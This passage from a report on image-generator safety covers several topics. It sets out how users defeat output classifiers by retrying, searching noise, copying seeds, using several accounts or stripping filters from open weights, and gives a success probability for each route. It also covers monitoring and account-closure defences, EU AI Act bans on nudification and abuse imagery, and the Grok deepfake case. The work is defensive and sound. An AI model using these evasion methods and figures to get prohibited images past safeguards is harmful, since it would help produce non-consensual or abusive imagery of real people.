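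A second check that the user doesn't know about is useful only if its result stays hidden. If it blocks images immediately, the user sees more refusals and can search for images that pass both classifiers, as if they were one stricter classifier. The second check therefore has to run after delivery and report to the provider's staff. If it catches 60% of the prohibited images that the first check missed, and its errors are independent across images, a user has a 6.4% chance of getting three such images without alerting anyone. But the user already has the images by then, so this approach suits investigation better than prevention and is unsuitable as the main protection against content that must never reach a user.

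Rando and colleagues argue that security should not depend on keeping a system's components secret, and that hiding the filter's concepts kept developers from noticing that it ignored violence. They recovered the hidden concepts, which supports their argument, but they had the filter's code and embeddings, which users of a hosted model normally don't have. A reasonable compromise is to publish what the service prohibits and the known limits of its checks, and to keep private only what the provider can easily replace, such as the exact threshold or the choice of second classifier. The service should still be acceptably safe if those details leak.

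### Monitoring sequences of requests

A noise search can leave a pattern across requests even when each one looks normal. Independent noise arrays for Stable Diffusion are nearly always about 181 units apart, so if a user submits two that are only 20 units apart, the user almost certainly derived one from the other or both from a common source. If users can't supply noise, the provider can look for long runs of similar prompts instead.

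The provider can also track the classifier's scores over time, including scores it doesn't show the user. Scores from independent retries of one prompt should show no trend, whereas a search that is making progress against the classifier should lower them towards the threshold. A run of blocked images followed by several that barely pass therefore deserves more attention than the same number of blocks spread over a month.

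People who are only trying to improve a picture leave patterns similar to those of people looking for prohibited content. Since few users are looking for such content, most accounts with an unusual pattern probably belong to innocent users. Before suspending an account, the provider can run a slower, more accurate classifier on its images or ask a person to review them. Only a small share of images needs this extra check, which keeps the cost down.

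Monitoring, like a cap on attempts, works less well when someone spreads a search across several accounts. Comparing arrays and prompts across accounts can reveal some of these searches, but it requires the provider to keep more data about everyone. A provider that deletes requests quickly for privacy reasons could keep only a compact fingerprint of each array, which would let it recognise similar arrays without storing the picture.

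## Deciding whether the combined protection is enough

After testing each safeguard, a provider still has to decide whether to release the whole system, and the answer can depend on how people will access the generator. The provider could host it without a seed setting, host it with an integer seed, or publish the weights. These options can be compared using the earlier illustrative figures, in which the generator fails on 7% of its images from a certain prompt and the output classifier in both hosted versions misses 5% of those failures.

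### Closing an account at the third block

Without a seed setting, a user needs 198 images for an even chance of success. At ten seconds each, these take 33 minutes to generate, and the classifier blocks about 13 of them. A provider that closes accounts at the third blocked image will usually close the user's account much sooner, after about seven and a half minutes on average.

If the classifier's misses are independent, the chance that a prohibited image gets through before the third block is

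$$1 - 0.95^3 = 0.143$$

or 14.3%. Only the classifier's miss rate matters here, because harmless images count neither as successes nor as blocks. If retraining cut the generator's failure rate from 7% to 1%, the third block would come after about 53 minutes, but a user who kept going would still have a 14.3% chance. Retraining does protect people who never wanted such an image, and it defeats some users who give up early.

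To lower the 14.3%, the provider has to improve the classifier or close accounts sooner. Reducing it to 1% with three blocks would require a miss rate of about 0.33%. Showing a miss rate that low with 95% confidence would require a test in which the classifier catches about 900 prohibited images without a miss. Smaller tests leave more uncertainty. If a classifier misses 10 of 200 images, its measured miss rate is 5%, but the 95% upper confidence limit is about 8%, which would raise the 14.3% to about 23%.

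The provider also has to suspend the account immediately after the third block and review it afterwards. If it waits an hour for a person to review the block first, the user can make another 360 images, and their chance of success rises to about 76%.

Several things change the 14.3% figure:

- **More accounts.** With ten accounts, a user's chance rises to 79%, and with twenty it reaches 95%. The same thing happens across users. If 1,000 people each try with one account until it closes, about 143 of them will get at least one prohibited image.
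- **Wrongful blocks.** If the classifier also blocks 1% of harmless images, accounts close sooner and the chance falls to 12.7%. The generator's failure rate now matters, since a safer generator produces more harmless images, and so more wrongful blocks, for each prohibited one. At a failure rate of 1%, the user's chance is 7.3%. But the same blocks also close honest users' accounts. If reviewers remove every wrongful block from the count, the figure returns to 14.3%.
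- **Correlated misses.** Take again the classifier that misses 1% of ordinary prohibited images and 41% of unusual ones, or 5% overall. A user whose prompt gives only ordinary ones has a 3% chance before the account closes, while one whose prompt gives only unusual ones has a 79% chance. If nine in ten users get only ordinary prohibited images and the rest get only unusual ones, the average is 10.6%. That looks better than 14.3%, but it hides a prompt that defeats the system most of the time.

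### The same generator in three deployments

Letting users choose an integer seed leaves all the hosted safeguards in place but weakens account closure. Once one user has succeeded, other people may be able to repeat the result on their first try, with no blocked images to trigger a closure. For many kinds of content this adds little risk, because the first user could share the picture instead. Seed control matters more if users can upload photographs, because a prompt and seed that worked on one person's photograph might also work on another's.

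A provider can reduce this risk by combining the user's chosen seed with a secret that differs for each account. Users could then repeat their own pictures, but anyone else who copied the seed would get different noise. If the provider can't do this, it can launch the service without the seed setting and add it later.

With open weights, the user can leave out the classifier, and the developer has no account to close. The only remaining protection is the generator's own, which fails on 7% of tries. At that rate, a user has an even chance of getting a prohibited image within 10 tries, which take less than two minutes, and a 95% chance within 42. Cutting the failure rate to 1% would raise the number of tries needed for an even chance to 69, which would still take under 12 minutes. Users can also train the model further to restore what the developer removed.

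| | Hosted, no seed setting | Hosted, integer seed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections that survive | Safer training, prompt filter, output classifier, monitoring and account closure | The same, but copied seeds can avoid account closure | Only what training built into the weights |
| Result in the example | 14.3% chance per account | 14.3% for the first user, possibly near 100% for anyone who copies a success | Even chance within 10 images |
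| Measure before release | Rate at which generator and classifier fail together on the worst prompts; miss rate for each kind of image; delay before closure | Also how often a copied seed works on another account, and how quickly staff can disable it | Failure rate without filters; results of noise searches; time needed to restore removed content |
| Grounds for refusing or delaying release | The chance per account exceeds the provider's limit, or a known prompt regularly gets through | Copied successes work and staff can't disable them quickly | The generator alone exceeds the limit, or brief further training restores the content |

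The provider should set a separate limit for each kind of content before it sees the results. A 14.3% chance might be tolerable for gore that breaks the provider's own rules, but it is far too high for sexual images of children.

Releasing open weights calls for the strictest standard because the developer can't recall downloaded copies. In this example, the developer should not publish the weights if the prohibited content is illegal. It could host the model first and learn how people misuse it, but a good record there wouldn't show that the weights are safe to publish, since that record depends on safeguards that users of the weights can remove.

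### What European law requires

In the European Union, the provider's own limits must also satisfy the law. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) added two bans to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One covers AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit depictions of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026), and the bans have applied since 2 December.

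The bans can reach a general-purpose image generator, even if its provider never intended it to make such material. Releasing one is illegal if the prohibited content is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and if the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent that outcome and to correct observed or reported misuse. *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear* (Soares, 2026) quotes a regulator in Luxembourg calling the measure "not a strict prohibition" because it depends on a system's purpose and use, not on the technology itself.

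The law doesn't prescribe particular safeguards. Examples in its recitals, the explanatory passages before the articles, include data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails, content filters, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The assessment must account for foreseeable attempts to bypass them without significant technical modification.

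The articles and recitals on these bans don't mention seeds or retrying. But neither retrying nor choosing a seed in a menu requires technical modification, so a provider should expect authorities to treat both as foreseeable. A safety test with one seed per prompt would then be poor evidence that the safeguards work. An integer seed could also make it easier to show that an outcome is reproducible, although the law doesn't define that word and a court may read it more broadly.

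The law sets no acceptable failure rate either. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the content, while the recital also accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A service that gives each determined user a 14.3% chance of generating the content would probably not meet the stricter wording.

Open-weight releases get some allowance because, under the recital, corrective measures should be reasonable for the way a provider distributes its system, with open-source releases given as an example. This affects what the provider must do after someone gets around the safeguards, but the safeguards must still be adequate at release. It is less clear whether further training by a user counts as a significant technical modification. Leaving out a separate output classifier takes so little effort that a provider would be unwise to assume it counts as one.

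The bans are narrower than most tests researchers run. The ban on intimate imagery doesn't cover nude pictures of people who don't exist, so a general nudity benchmark is a poor measure of compliance. A provider needs tests that generate pictures of identifiable people who have agreed to take part, including tests of any feature that edits uploaded photographs.

Testing for child sexual abuse material is legally harder. According to the recitals, the ban should not prevent legitimate red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat the safeguards) where national law provides a defence for it. Other criminal law may still apply, so a provider needs legal advice in each country before testing.

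The AI Act also affects services that let users turn off a watermark, because it requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable way (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The marking requirement would be difficult to reconcile with an arrangement like Imagen's, in which users had to switch off the watermark before they could choose a seed.

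A company that breaks the ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, including start-ups, the lower figure applies. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that national authorities and the EU's AI Office will enforce the ban, and that the European Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The final guidelines may settle some of these questions.

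On the first day of enforcement, nine of the ten most popular websites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU, according to a think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed their regulators. Providers still have reason to comply now, since people can also bring complaints directly to court.

### The Grok case

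The scandal that led to the ban involved Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built into the social network X. In late December 2025, Grok became able to edit pictures. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes how users then created large numbers of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls and shared them directly on X. Authorities soon opened investigations under EU rules on online platforms and data protection.

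The scale is uncertain. *Europska unija raspravlja o zabrani AI pornografije*, a Croatian news report from Dalmacija Danas, cites an estimate by unnamed organisations of about three million images in 11 days, including tens of thousands that involved minors. The report doesn't explain how they arrived at these numbers.

These accounts attribute the images to an editing feature that ordinary users could reach, and none mentions chosen seeds or altered noise. Some users probably retried, but three million images in 11 days, or about three every second, is too many to depend on finding rare seeds. A provider should therefore confirm that its safeguards stop plain requests before it puts much effort into noise searches.

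X announced changes to reduce the spread of such images, but the changes did not apply to people who used Grok's built-in assistant, according to a Politico report cited in BABL AI's *EU Weighs Ban on ‘Nudification’ Apps After Grok Deepfake Scandal* (2026). A provider has to test a fix in every interface that reaches the same generator.

The Dutch newspaper AD tested a later update and concluded that it seemed to have removed all restraint, according to Biometric Update's *Europe formalizes concerns about GenAI-enabled nonconsensual deepfakes*. The example described was a video of the Dutch parliament giving the Nazi salute, so it doesn't show that the protection against intimate imagery had weakened. Still, the result is a good reason for providers to repeat their safety tests for every kind of prohibited content before each update.

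Some of the Grok images might not fall under the new ban. UA.News mentions a fake picture of Sweden's deputy prime minister in a bikini, while the law covers only images that expose intimate parts or show sexually explicit activity. A provider that blocks only what the ban covers would let pictures like this through.

### Signs that protection is weakening

Safeguards that were adequate at release can become inadequate as users learn, models change and new features appear. The provider needs to measure them regularly to notice this, because its count of blocked images doesn't include the ones its classifier misses.

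Checking delivered images at random is slow. If 50 prohibited images get through among a million a day, as in the earlier example, reviewers have to look at about 20,000 images to find one. It is more efficient to review mostly images that scored just below the classifier's threshold, plus a smaller random sample in case the classifier gives some kinds of prohibited image very low scores.

The provider should also rerun a private set of test prompts every week, using fresh seeds and the settings customers get. Some prompts should stay the same so that results are comparable, and others should change so that developers don't tune the system to the test.

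| Sign | Likely meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The test prompts fail more often after an update | The update weakened the generator or a filter | Restore the previous version and repeat the release tests |
| Blocks fall, but reviewers find more prohibited images among those delivered | Users have found images that the classifier misses | Send similar images to a second classifier or a person, then retrain the first |
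| Many accounts use the same unusual prompt and seed | Someone has shared a combination that works | Disable it, check every image it produced and, if it keeps happening, withdraw the seed setting |
| New accounts repeatedly reach the third block with similar prompts | One person or group is using several accounts | Count their blocks together and make new accounts harder to open |
| More users win appeals against blocks | The classifier is blocking more harmless images | Retrain it on those images; raising its threshold would also let more prohibited images through |
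| Accounts stay open longer after the third block | Reviews or automatic suspensions are running late | Suspend accounts automatically until the backlog clears |
| Victims, users or journalists report a prohibited image | At least one failure reached the public | Remove the image, find the cause in the logs, and look for similar images |

The provider needs to set a trigger for each sign in advance. For example, if a service normally gets two confirmed reports a month, six or more would occur by chance in fewer than 2% of months, so six would justify an investigation. For sexual images of children, one confirmed report is enough, and the provider should switch off the affected feature while it looks for the cause.

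The developer of an open-weight model has no record of blocks or requests, so it has to look for altered versions on model-sharing sites and rely on outside reports. It can stop offering the download, ask those sites to remove dangerous versions, and correct the next release, but anyone who already has the weights can keep using them.
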